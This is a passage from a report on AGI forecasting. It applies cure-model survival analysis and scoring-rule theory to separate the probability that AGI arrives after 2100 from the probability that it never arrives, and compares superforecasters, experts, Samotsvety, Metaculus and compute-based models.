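Müller and Bostrom's respondents could answer "never", but the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament could not. They left a median probability of 25.2% after 2100, and how much of that meant AGI would never arrive can only be inferred from their forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. One method is to draw a smooth curve through the three forecasts and see where it levels off. Medical statisticians have used this idea since the 1940s to estimate how many patients a treatment has cured, and they have worked out when it fails.

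### Whether AGI arrives, and when

Let π be the eventual-arrival probability, the probability that AGI arrives at some date, however late. Let G(t) be the probability that it arrives by year t, assuming that it arrives at all. Then

F(t) = π × G(t)

G eventually rises to 100% because it covers only the cases in which AGI arrives, so F levels off at π. The probability that AGI never arrives is 1 − π, and the probability that it arrives after the cut-off date H is π − F(H).

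Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is 90% likely to arrive eventually and, if it does, 80% likely to arrive by 2100. Her probability of AGI by 2100 is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. The remaining 28% is 18% for arrival after 2100 and 10% for never.

The 2026 expert panel's two answers can also be multiplied together, but its dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, not just that it arrives eventually. Its 80% is therefore F(2100), the probability of arrival before 2100, and π, the probability that AGI ever arrives, could be anything from 80% to 100%.

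The formula comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times. Most of its methods assume that the event eventually happens to everyone. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues explain in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) that cure models drop this assumption. In a cancer trial, π is the share of patients who will eventually relapse and G describes when they do. In *A two-sample comparison of mean survival times of uncured sub-populations* (2023), Dobler and Musta give cured patients an infinite event time, just as T is infinite if AGI never arrives. They also list uses outside medicine, such as modelling the time until people marry, start smoking or are rearrested after leaving prison.

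### When observation stops too early

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues analyse data on 261 leukaemia patients from one treatment group in a larger trial. They count it as an event if the treatment failed to bring remission, the leukaemia came back or the patient died. The last recorded event came 4.6 years after the patient joined the trial, while the longest follow-up was 7.3 years. Between those times, the share of patients free of any event stayed at about 33%. This long plateau suggests that most patients who were going to relapse had already done so, and that the rest were cured.

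They then cut the same data off after one year. Events were still happening shortly before the cut-off, so the curve had no plateau, and nobody could have read the 33% from it.

To estimate the cured share from the data, statisticians need to observe patients until everyone who is going to relapse has had time to do so, a condition they call sufficient follow-up. If a trial ends sooner, a patient who is still well may be cured or may relapse later, and the two cases are, in the tutorial's words, "observationally indistinguishable".

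The follow-up period for an AGI forecast is the range of dates the question covers. The superforecasters' median probabilities rise by 54 percentage points between 2050 and 2100, so they are more like the leukaemia data after one year than after seven. They may level off in 2101 or keep rising for centuries.

Without further assumptions, the most that can be said about never is

0 ≤ 1 − π ≤ 1 − F(H)

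The upper limit holds because the probability that AGI never arrives is part of the remaining probability. Any value v in the range is possible. Assigning v to "never" and the rest of the remaining probability to the year 2150 gives a valid set of beliefs that agrees with all the forecaster's answers up to the cut-off.

The superforecasters' medians therefore allow a probability of anywhere from 0% to 25.2% that AGI never arrives. The range is 0% to 20% for the expert panel's median and 0% to 1.4% for the Metaculus community's general AI forecast in August 2025. The range is narrow only when the forecaster leaves little probability after the cut-off.

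### Three curves through the same forecasts

To get a single number, an analyst has to assume a shape for G. Hadshar gives only the medians, so the curves below are new calculations from them, not results from the tournament. They count t in years from 2022, which puts the three forecasts at t = 8, 28 and 78. All three formulas are standard choices for waiting times:

- Weibull: G(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/a)^b)
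- Log-logistic: G(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/a)^(−b))
- Log-normal: G(t) = Φ((ln t − m)/s), where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve

Each formula has two adjustable numbers, and π is a third. Three forecasts are just enough to fix three unknowns.

The Weibull curve passes through all three medians if π = 0.759, a = 44.2 and b = 2.53. In 2100, for example, (78/44.2)^2.53 is about 4.2, and e^(−4.2) is about 0.015, so F = 0.759 × 0.985 = 74.8%. The log-logistic curve also passes through all three, with π = 0.933, a = 45.6 and b = 2.60.

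No log-normal curve with π at or below 1 matches the medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100. With π = 1, m = 3.90 and s = 0.687, the curve matches the medians for 2050 and 2100 but gives 0.4% for 2030 instead of 1%. Lower values of π make this error larger.

| Curve | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | By 2200 | Late (after 2100) | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' medians | 1.0% | 20.5% | 74.8% | – | – | – |
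| Weibull | 1.0% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 1.1% | 24.1% |
| Log-logistic | 1.0% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 90.7% | 18.5% | 6.7% |
| Log-normal | 0.4% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 96.9% | 25.2% | 0% |

The same forecasts give a 24%, 7% or zero chance that AGI never arrives, depending on the formula fitted to them. The log-normal gives 0.4% for 2030, while the median forecast is 1%, but this small gap isn't a good reason to reject the log-normal. The median for that year comes from about 30 people, and someone who believed 0.4% could easily have rounded it to 1%.

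The curves disagree because they make different assumptions about long waits. If AGI will eventually arrive but hasn't by 2100, the Weibull curve gives it about a 13% chance of arriving in the following year, and that chance keeps growing. Almost all arrivals under this curve therefore happen by the early 22nd century, so nearly all of the 25.2% it leaves after 2100 must be the probability that AGI never arrives. The other two curves give a chance below 3% a year and falling, so much of the 25.2% could be late arrivals. The Bostrom question stopped at 2100, so the superforecasters' answers to it don't cover such waits. Their answers on "advanced AI" extended into the 22nd century, with a median 95% date of 2120, but that question used a different test.

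The Weibull result also depends heavily on the smallest of the three forecasts, the median for 2030. With the actual median of 1%, the curve gives a one in four chance that AGI never arrives. If the median had been 2%, that chance would be 13.5%, and if it had been 2.5%, the chance would be close to zero.

A formula can still make π look like something the analyst has measured. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "identifiable". The first is that different values of π can't produce the same complete curve. A cure model with a Weibull, log-logistic or log-normal G meets this condition because of its formula, whatever anyone has observed. The second is that the available data can determine π, which requires a long enough follow-up.

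One check they describe looks at the patients who are not cured. It takes the share of them who are still waiting for the event at the end of the study and divides it by the share of all patients who are still waiting. The recommended limit is 0.05. The leukaemia data score 0.006. Applied to the superforecasters' medians, the check gives 0.06 for the Weibull curve and 0.79 for the log-logistic curve, so both fail. (With only three medians instead of a trial's worth of patients, this is an illustration, not a proper test.)

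The tutorial cites a study of six cancer trials that compared cure models' estimates of average survival at two lengths of follow-up. The early estimates could differ substantially from the later ones, and in no predictable direction, so an analyst couldn't correct for a short follow-up by always adjusting the estimate the same way.

Some statisticians have developed estimates for studies that end too early, using extreme value theory to extend the curve. These estimates replace a formula for the whole curve with an assumption about its tail, but the tail is what people disagree about for AGI. AI Impacts makes an even stronger assumption when it fits gamma curves to researchers' answers, since every such curve has π = 1, meaning that AGI is certain to arrive eventually.

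### Medians from different people

Even with the right formula, the fitted π might not describe any forecaster, because different people may be in the middle for each date. Three invented forecasters reproduce the tournament's medians exactly:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Ever (π) | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | 0.5% | 20.5% | 60% | 62% | 38% |
| Hugo | 1% | 10% | 74.8% | 98% | 2% |
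| Ines | 5% | 50% | 95% | 96% | 4% |
| Median | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 96% | 4% |

None of the three forecasters holds the beliefs in the bottom row. A Weibull curve fitted to the medians for the three dates gives a 24% probability that AGI never arrives, but the forecasters' median answer is 4%. Two of them consider that outcome very unlikely, and only Greta gives it a substantial probability.

An analyst who had each person's answers could avoid this problem by fitting a separate curve for each forecaster. The analyst would still have to choose a formula, and would have only three points per forecaster.

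### Why no score can tell them apart

Curve-fitting can't separate late arrival from never, and neither can a good scoring rule if it scores both as the same outcome. Forecasters then earn no extra points in the long run for accurate beliefs about never, so readers can't use the scores to learn whose beliefs about it to trust.

To prove it, take any scoring rule and any report R that a forecaster might submit. If AGI arrives by the cut-off H, the score depends on R and the arrival date. If it doesn't, the score is S(R, none), whatever happens later. Let A be the part of her expected score that comes from arrival by H, let ℓ be her probability of late arrival, and let v be her probability of never. Her expected score is

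A + ℓ × S(R, none) + v × S(R, none) = A + (ℓ + v) × S(R, none)

A forecaster's expected score includes her probability of late arrival, ℓ, and her probability that AGI never arrives, v, only as the sum ℓ + v. This sum equals 1 − F(H), the probability she leaves beyond the cut-off H. If she moves probability from late arrival to never, the sum doesn't change, so her expected score stays the same.

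Consider Jonas and Kira, who both give AGI by 2100 a probability of 75%. Jonas splits the rest into 24% for late arrival and 1% for never, and Kira does the opposite. On Metaculus's scale for yes-or-no questions, a 75% forecast earns about 58.5 points if AGI arrives and loses 100 if it doesn't. Their expected scores are:

- Jonas: 0.75 × 58.5 − 0.24 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = 18.9
- Kira: 0.75 × 58.5 − 0.01 × 100 − 0.24 × 100 = 18.9

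They could answer a thousand questions of this kind, about a thousand different technologies, and their records would still be identical.

Adding separate boxes for "after 2100" and "never" doesn't help if the organisers score the forecasts in 2100. Jonas and Kira expect the same score from any given report, so the same report is best for both. A rule that made Jonas strictly prefer reporting his own 24–1 split would make Kira prefer it too, even though it misstates her beliefs. If the rule gave a bonus for probability in the "after 2100" box, both would put all 25% there.

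The result also applies outside AGI forecasting. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) build scores for studies that end before every event has happened. Their method combines all the probability beyond the cut-off into one outcome before scoring a forecast. To do as well as the true distribution, a forecast has to match it up to the cut-off and in the total probability beyond, but it can divide that total in any way.

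In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) give an example from the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, in which they forecast when the wind on Botany Bay in Sydney will first exceed 15 knots during an 18-hour period. If the forecast has no wind that strong in the period, they enter a dummy time of 1,000 hours, though any number above 18 would earn the same score. They note that the same approach works when the event may never happen.

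The proof doesn't cover reciprocal scoring, which doesn't depend on the outcome.

### Questions that would narrow the split

Doctors who want to follow patients for longer have to wait, but a question writer can ask AGI forecasters about 2200 today, because they already have beliefs about the 22nd century or can form some.

The three curves above give a 24.1%, 9.3% and 3.1% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2200, so a superforecaster's answer to a question with that later cut-off would have been strong evidence about which curve, if any, described her beliefs. It would also have lowered the upper limit on her probability that AGI never arrives to the probability she gave of it not arriving by 2200.

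A later cut-off also makes scores better at distinguishing forecasters, once that date arrives. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products that fail after different lengths of time. One forecaster knew only the general pattern of failures, while the other had some information about each product. Both forecast the time by which each product was 90% likely to have failed. With a cut-off of six months, both had an average penalty of 0.096, because in about 97% of cases both answers lay beyond the cut-off. With a cut-off of 12 months, the average penalty was 0.474 for the first forecaster and 0.350 for the better-informed one.

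Moving the cut-off can reverse a comparison. Dobler and Musta imagine a treatment that cures 20% of patients, while the others live 24 months on average. A second treatment cures nobody, but its patients live 60 months on average. If a study counts survival only up to 120 months, the first treatment averages 43 months and looks worse than the second. If it counts up to 240 months, the first averages 67 and looks better. Similarly, a forecaster who expects AGI by 2050 or never may give a higher probability than her colleagues that it arrives by 2050, but a lower probability that it arrives by 2200.

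However late the cut-off, some of the probability beyond it could be for later arrival. Asking "Will AGI ever arrive?" removes this ambiguity, because the answer is π. Forecasters could instead estimate how likely AGI is to arrive later if it hasn't arrived by 2100. If a superforecaster leaves 25.2% after 2100 and estimates 60%, their probability that AGI never arrives is 0.252 × 0.4, or about 10%. Asking whether AGI will ever arrive also lets an analyst check for contradictions, since a forecaster who gives this a lower probability than AGI by 2100 is being inconsistent.

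The difficulty is scoring the answers. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 ways to reward honesty when nobody can check the truth, and points out that proper scoring rules still work when a check is unlikely but possible. For example, an organiser can ask whether ten studies would replicate and then repeat only one. A small chance of being scored shrinks every expected score by the same factor, so honest answers still have the highest expected score.

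Scoring encourages honest forecasts only if a question is equally likely to be scored whichever answer is true. The question of whether AGI will ever arrive can be scored only if it does, so forecasters are rewarded for overstating the probability that it will.

An organiser could use reciprocal scoring for the "ever" question or offer no reward. Lehmann thinks the evidence for methods that compare people's answers with one another is still too sparse and weak to recommend them for science, policy or business. In one of the more encouraging results he reports, scoring people's forecasts of unlikely events against the combined estimates of others improved their accuracy about as much as scoring them against real outcomes. Many forecasters would count AGI never arriving as an unlikely event.

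The organiser could also ask why AGI might not arrive by 2100, then how likely it would be to arrive later in each case. Clara, the invented forecaster who leaves 25% after 2100, might answer as follows:

| Situation in 2100 | Probability | Chance that AGI arrives later | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research continues but hasn't succeeded | 14% | 90% | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| A worldwide ban is in force | 5% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
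| Civilisation has collapsed | 4% | 25% | 1% | 3% |
| Humanity is extinct | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Total | 25% | | 16.6% | 8.4% |

Two people who disagree about the probability that AGI never arrives could use such a table to see whether they disagree about how likely a ban is or about how long it would last. Describing the causes may raise the total probability that forecasters give, as support theory predicts, so the organiser should ask for the total (25% here) first and then have forecasters divide it among the causes.

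Most of the probabilities in the first column could be scored in 2100, because anyone alive then could see whether a ban was in force. The exception is extinction, which would leave no one to score the forecast. Lehmann compares asking about extinction to asking an adviser whether the firm that pays her will go bankrupt. The adviser is paid only if the firm survives, so her best answer is a zero chance of bankruptcy, whatever she believes.

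The chances of arrival after 2100 would take longer to score, and some of them would never be scored at all:

| Question | AGI arrives by 2100 | AGI arrives after 2100 | AGI never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AGI arrive by 2200? | scored on arrival | scored on arrival or in 2200, whichever is first | scored in 2200 |
| Will AGI ever arrive? | scored on arrival | scored on arrival | never scored |
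| If AGI hasn't arrived by 2100, will it arrive later? | cancelled | scored on arrival | never scored |
| Will 2100 end with a ban in force and no AGI? | scored on arrival | scored in 2100 | scored in 2100 |

(The last column assumes that somebody is still there to do the scoring.)

Questions about causes can also have much earlier cut-off dates. An organiser could ask whether a worldwide ban will be in force in 2035 and score the answers that year. This would test forecasters' judgment about one obstacle while they were still alive to learn from the result, though it wouldn't settle whether a ban could last for ever.

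## What forecasters have said about the time after 2100

A few forecasters have indicated how they divide the probability they leave after 2100 between AGI arriving late and never arriving. The clearest evidence comes from eight members of one forecasting group, who in January 2023 left an average of 19% after 2100. Their other answers imply that between 2.5 and 12 of those 19 percentage points were for AGI never arriving. The evidence from the 2022 tournament and from prediction platforms is weaker.

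### Eight forecasters with dates past 2100

Samotsvety is a forecasting group whose track record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year. Its members met on 21 January 2023 to update their AGI forecasts (Samotsvety, 2023). They counted AGI as arriving once someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person who has better general knowledge than 95% of the population and can consult experts. Judges might be able to identify an AI long after it had become very capable, so the group told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition.

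On average, the forecasters gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Each was also asked for the years by which AGI was 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the 90% years partly show how they divided the probability left after 2100.

Two of the eight answered "N/A" for the 90% year. They put the probability that AGI ever arrives between 80% and 90%, which leaves a 10% to 20% chance that it never does. The other six named a year, so they gave at most a 10% chance that AGI never arrives. If that year is after 2100, some of the probability they left beyond 2100 must be for late arrival. For example, F9 gave AGI a 67% chance by 2100 and a 90% chance by 2250, so at least 23 percentage points were for arrival after 2100.

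| Forecaster | By 2050 | By 2100 | 90% likely by | Left after 2100 | Late arrival | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 75% | 78% | N/A | 22% | 2–12% | 10–20% |
| F3 | 70% | 87% | 2120 | 13% | 3–13% | 0–10% |
| F4 | 58% | 93% | 2088 | 7% | 0–7% | 0–7% |
| F5 | 73% | 91% | 2075 | 9% | 0–9% | 0–9% |
| F6 | 65% | 80% | N/A | 20% | 0–10% | 10–20% |
| F7 | 65% | 80% | 2250 | 20% | 10–20% | 0–10% |
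| F8 | 50% | 70% | 2200 | 30% | 20–30% | 0–10% |
| F9 | 44% | 67% | 2250 | 33% | 23–33% | 0–10% |
| Average | 63% | 81% | – | 19% | 7–17% | 2.5–12% |

The last two columns are new calculations from the group's figures. They assume that the six forecasters who named a 90% year allowed for the possibility that AGI never arrives, as the two who answered "N/A" did. The six forecasters' answers are at least consistent with this assumption. F4 and F5, who gave AGI more than a 90% chance by 2100, named years before 2100, and the other four named later years.

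F8 and F9 left the most probability after 2100, at 30% and 33%, but they were not the forecasters most inclined to think AGI would never arrive. At least two-thirds of each figure was for late arrival. F1 gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2050 but added only 3 points for the following half-century. F1 thought AGI would probably either come in the next few decades or be prevented by a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover.

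F6 was also thinking of catastrophes, but only ones not caused by misaligned AI, presumably because a takeover by such an AI would mean AGI had already arrived. F6 added that more advanced AI would make these catastrophes more likely, for example if armed forces used it in nuclear command and control. Neither F1 nor F6 cited technical impossibility.

Samotsvety's published average for the year by which AGI is 90% likely is 2164, but it covers only the six forecasters who named a year. If the two "N/A" answers count as later than any date, the median for all eight is 2225. Leaving out the "N/A" answers makes the group look more confident that AGI will eventually arrive than it was.

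Eight people from one group are a small sample, and Samotsvety warns that members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part. Most had read or skimmed the same report on existential risk from power-seeking AI. Both estimates of eventual arrival are ranges, and the group calls one of them very uncertain. The forecasts predate GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and the group's views were already changing. In an earlier round, its members had given AGI a 73% chance by 2100, leaving 27% beyond that date.

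### What a 95% date of 2120 means

The superforecasters' median answer to the tournament's Question 44 made "advanced AI" 95% likely by 2120. Hadshar doesn't report any instruction on how to treat the possibility that nobody ever builds such a system, so it is unclear whether the remaining 5% includes it.

If the superforecasters' answers allowed for the possibility that AGI never arrives, anyone who named a 95% date gave that possibility at most 5%. The median 95% date was 2120, so at least half of the superforecasters left at most 5% for AGI arriving after 2120 or never arriving.

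If the forecasters assumed that somebody would eventually build the system, the date of 2120 describes only how long that might take. A forecaster who saw a 20% chance that it would never be built could still name 2120 as the 95% date, but her overall probability of advanced AI by that year would be 0.8 × 95% = 76%.

At least one participant allowed for the possibility that the goal is never achieved. According to one team's rationale, its "high end forecast" was never, because the likelihood of human extinction at long dates is above 5%. This reasoning is correct for a forecaster who allows for that possibility. The rationale doesn't give the number of teammates who agreed or the year, if any, that such a forecaster entered.

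The tournament's other AGI question gives a reason to suspect that some superforecasters did the opposite. A log-normal curve with a 50% date of 2060 and a 95% date of 2120 gives advanced AI a 30% chance by 2050 and an 89% chance by 2100. The superforecasters' medians for Bostrom affirming AGI were much lower for 2100, at 74.8%, and somewhat lower for 2050, at 20.5%. If the curve assumes eventual arrival, and the probability of eventual arrival is 84%, the forecasts become:

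- By 2050: 0.84 × 30% = 25%
- By 2100: 0.84 × 89% = 75%

These figures are close to the medians for the Bostrom question, and they would leave a 16% probability for "never". But the two questions used different tests and different answer formats, and either difference could also explain the gap. The 2120 date is therefore compatible with a probability for "never" that is under 5% and with one several times higher.

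### Reasons for "no by 2100"

The teams' written rationales give no probability for "never", but they give reasons why the Bostrom question might not resolve Yes. One team listed existential risks, slow scientific progress, unknown theoretical impossibilities and the difficulty of convincing Bostrom. The table adds reasons that Hadshar collected from other teams and from related questions, and sorts them by what would happen after 2100.

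| Reason | What it implies |
|---|---|
| AGI needs much more research or new breakthroughs | late arrival |
| A war or catastrophe sets humanity back by decades | late arrival, if research recovers |
| Governments or developers deliberately slow AI down | late arrival if the restrictions end, never if they don't |
| Humanity goes extinct | never |
| An unknown theoretical barrier makes AGI impossible | never |
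| We live in a simulation whose operators block AGI | never |
| Bostrom is not convinced | AGI may already exist |

The word "catastrophe" can belong on either side. One team thought the likeliest obstacle was a disaster, not caused by AI, that set humankind back by years or decades. Such a disaster would delay AGI, whereas extinction would rule it out. (Oddly, the comment accompanied the argument for a 100% chance by 2050.)

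If AGI exists by 2100 but Bostrom hasn't affirmed it, the question won't count it. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is 80% likely to exist by 2100 and that, if it does, Bostrom is 93.5% likely to have affirmed it by then. Her forecast for the question is 0.8 × 93.5% = 74.8%, the same as the superforecasters' median. Of the remaining 25.2%, 5.2 percentage points are for AGI that exists by 2100 without Bostrom's affirmation, and 20 points are for the chance that AGI arrives later or never. Counting all 25.2 points as doubt that AGI will exist by 2100 would overstate her doubt by about a quarter.

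The rationales contain more reasons why AGI might be delayed than why it might never arrive. The reasons for delay include scarce training data, unsustainable spending, economic downturns and attacks on AI systems. This is weak evidence of how the probability after 2100 divides between late arrival and no arrival, because the teams were also explaining low forecasts for 2030 and 2050, for which a delay of a few decades is enough. A reason that appears in many comments may also still be unlikely.

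### Questions with later cut-offs or a "never" answer

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about the risks of AI a question with no cut-off: by what year, "if ever", would they agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future? The median answer was 2045 among the 11 who were concerned about AI and 2450 among the 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

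At least half of the sceptics who answered must therefore have named 2450 or an earlier year. Rosenberg and colleagues also report that many of them expected AI to become very powerful eventually, but not before 2100. One sceptic said he would see the risk very differently if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

These answers suggest that people who seem dismissive of AI this century may expect it to arrive later. But displacing humanity would require much more than AGI, and both groups put about 90% on AI exceeding humans at most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics' date of 2450 refers to displacement, so it doesn't show how they would divide the remaining 10% or so between AGI after 2100 and no AGI at all.

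In August 2025, the Metaculus crowd put only 1.4% of its probability after 2199 on the main AGI question, but someone who agreed with Samotsvety's F1 or F6 about catastrophes would have to put at least 10% there. The crowd may think such catastrophes are far less likely, or forecasters may be leaving them out because they can't earn points for predicting extinction. The crowd may also be unusually interested in AI, as *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, suggests.

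An older Metaculus question about AGI, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect…* (2020), had a scale that ended in 2110, and the crowd left a 1.1% probability beyond it. But its 81 forecasters were predicting the date that other forecasters would give in 2022. Someone could be sure that this date would fall before 2110 and still seriously doubt that AGI would arrive by then.

The Manifold market *In which year will a majority of AI researchers concur* is about when most AI researchers will agree that a superintelligent and fairly general AI exists. Traders can bet on each year up to 2040, on "some year after 2040", or on researchers never reaching such a consensus. In early 2026 the probabilities were 32% for a year after 2040 and 4% for never, so "never" made up about a ninth of the probability beyond 2040.

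That ratio doesn't measure the split needed for this report, because the cut-off is 2040 instead of 2100 and the event is a consensus about superintelligence, which could come long after AGI. The "never" answer also says that such an AI is impossible to create. A trader who thought it possible, but expected humanity never to succeed, asked in the comments whether the answer covered that case and was told that it did. People who didn't read the comments may have bet on a narrower claim.

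Another trader asked how to tell a late consensus from no consensus if the market was still open in 2041, and suggested that a proof that AGI is impossible could settle it. Without such a proof, people who bet on "never" can profit only by selling their shares at a higher price, so they are in effect betting on other traders' opinions.

### The remainder in a model

Some forecasts for 2100 come from models of computing power, and the probability they leave beyond that year has a different meaning. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which reviews the history of such forecasts and presents a new model, notes that Hans Moravec based his predictions on the number of operations the human brain performs per second. In 1988 he predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

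A more recent example is Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, from a research organisation that studies trends in AI. It forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution if people deployed it widely. The model first draws a value for the computation needed to train such a system, based on how language models improve as they get larger. It then projects how much will be available each year. Transformative AI arrives in the first year in which

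spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency > computation needed

A computer repeats this calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The probability of transformative AI by 2100 is the share of runs in which the available computation has passed the requirement by then.

After the tournament, Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, replaced some of Epoch's assumptions with participants' forecasts. Epoch assumed that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' answers implied 6% to 11%. They also expected algorithms to improve more slowly. The results were:

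| Inputs | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's own | 70% | 76% | 80% | 20% |
| Tournament experts' | 49% | 65% | 74% | 26% |
| Superforecasters' | 38% | 53% | 66% | 34% |

The 34% in the bottom row is the share of runs in which computation still falls short in 2100. Many of those runs could succeed later. The model limits spending on a single training run to a small share of the world economy, so once spending reaches that limit it grows only as fast as the economy, by about 1.9% a year in Epoch's central projection. If a run is short by a factor of 10 in 2100 and nothing else improves, it needs another 122 years:

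ln 10 / ln 1.019 ≈ 122

In one run of the model, transformative AI would arrive in about 2222. That run is part of the probability left beyond the cut-off date, as is any run in which the simulated economy shrinks and there is never enough computation for transformative AI.

The model also leaves out most of the reasons people have given for why AGI might never arrive, including human extinction, a permanent ban and a theoretical barrier. It doesn't model a less demanding route to the same abilities either, but Epoch AI acknowledges that someone may find one and lowers the estimated requirement to compensate. Epoch AI adds that models of this kind can overstate the chance of very long waits, and that the results do not represent its authors' overall views.

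They aren't the superforecasters' views either. The model's 53% by 2070 is far above the 3.8% the superforecasters gave in the post-tournament survey. The survey defined transformative AI differently, but Hadshar thinks the participants would probably reject the model's assumptions anyway.

The remainder also depends on choices unrelated to whether AGI is possible. After several revisions, including faster projected growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency, the model gave a 91% probability of transformative AI by 2100 with Epoch's own inputs, which cut the remainder from 20% to 9%. Until January 2024, the model's charts omitted the remainder because they showed arrival dates on the assumption that transformative AI would arrive by 2100.

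Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, an earlier forecast based on computing power, gave about a 78% chance that the computation needed for transformative AI would be attainable by 2100. According to Hadshar, Cotra expected her model to underestimate the chance of transformative AI in the long run, because by then researchers would probably have found an entirely different path to it. This implies that she thought the remaining 22%, which covers both arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all, was too high.

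## Why superforecasters and experts differed

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast left 25.2% of the probability after 2100, and the experts' left 15%. Most of that difference comes from disagreement about the years before 2050, and the reasons participants gave were mainly about how fast AI research would advance.

### The gap at each date

The median forecasts of superforecasters and all experts differed by 2 percentage points for 2030, 25 for 2050 and 10 for 2100. A small difference in percentage points can be a large disagreement about an unlikely event, because 3% is only 2 points above 1% but three times as high. Odds, the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't, make such forecasts easier to compare. A forecast of 20%, for example, has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

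| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in percentage points | 2 | 25 | 10 |
| Superforecasters' odds | 0.010 | 0.26 | 2.97 |
| All experts' odds | 0.031 | 0.83 | 5.67 |
| Experts' odds divided by superforecasters' odds | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

On this measure, the groups disagreed as much about AGI by 2030 as about AGI by 2050, and less about AGI by 2100. They disagreed more about when AGI would arrive this century than about whether it would arrive by 2100.

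The same medians imply that the two groups gave AGI nearly the same chance of arriving between 2050 and 2100 if it hadn't arrived by 2050. The superforecasters left a 79.5% probability that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2050 and placed 54.3 of those points before 2100, which works out to a 68% chance. The experts left 54.5% and placed 39.5 points before 2100, or 72%.

This explains most of the gap in the remaining probability too. Suppose the superforecasters had agreed with the experts about 2050, at 45.5%, but kept their own 68% for the following half-century. They would have left about 17% after 2100 instead of 25.2%, which is most of the way to the experts' 15%. (These figures are approximate, since they combine medians for different dates.)

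### What participants argued about

Hadshar quotes the teams' rationales by team number without saying whether a superforecaster or an expert made each point, so the quotations show what people disagreed about but not which side each group took.

Participants who expected AGI soon pointed to recent results. One team listed five years of progress in vision, speech, language, image generation, planning and robot control. Another observed that AI researchers had often picked tasks that seemed impossible and accomplished them within a decade or two. Some accepted the scaling hypothesis, the view that larger models trained with more data and computation are enough to reach AGI without new theory.

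Their opponents doubted the trend would continue. Earlier approaches to machine learning had also improved quickly at first, then reached their limits. One team compared progress to an S-shaped curve, which initially looks exponential, so no one can tell early on where it will flatten. Others thought current methods were a dead end and that AGI would need at least one fundamental breakthrough, whose timing nobody can predict.

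Participants could also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. One team noted that a war might halt AI research or speed it up by starting an arms race. Another cited Gato, a DeepMind model that performed many different kinds of task, as proof that a single system can have diverse abilities. Sceptics of rapid progress replied that doing many things at once to a high standard might take more data and computing power than would be available on current trends.

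A disagreement about breakthroughs naturally produces a gap between forecasts that is widest in the middle of the century. In an invented example, a breakthrough takes 30 years on average and is equally likely in any year. A forecaster in 2022 who thinks AGI needs one breakthrough gives it a 61% chance by 2050 and a 93% chance by 2100. Her colleague thinks it needs two, one after the other, and gives 24% and 73%. The gap between them is 37 percentage points for 2050 but only 20 for 2100, although they still disagree about how many breakthroughs AGI needs.

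The other large argument was about whom to believe. One team wrote that Ajeya Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus community had all thought a great deal about the question, so people without strong counterarguments should defer to them somewhat. The team also noted that the Metaculus date for AGI had moved 15 years closer within months.

Other teams drew the opposite lesson from the same names. They listed Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019, and one team urged readers to be skeptical of all expert forecasts because AI experts and enthusiasts had been over-optimistic in the past. Another team argued that the field had no real experts, and that people who expected AGI soon should therefore get less weight.

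One team suspected that Metaculus forecasts were also optimistic, citing *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*. That is weak evidence, at least for arrival dates, because nearly all the date questions that had resolved did so early.

Deferring to several authorities can also mean counting one of them twice. One team quoted Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who gave AGI a 67% chance by 2100. He had combined three approaches: surveys of experts, which gave 70%; Cotra's biological anchors model, which gave 80%; and "semi-informative priors", which gave 20%. The semi-informative priors approach estimates AGI's chances from the success of comparable research efforts, without looking closely at AI. A forecaster who moved towards both Cotra and Karnofsky therefore counted Cotra's model twice. The three approaches left probabilities of 30%, 20% and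 80% beyond 2100, a far wider spread than the one between superforecasters and experts.

### Who the experts were

Whether to defer to the tournament's experts depends partly on how the organisers found them. They contacted university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a 2022 notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, directed people to a form that began with questions about their views on existential risk. Hundreds applied, and the organisers picked those with the most expertise, judging by their publications and work history.

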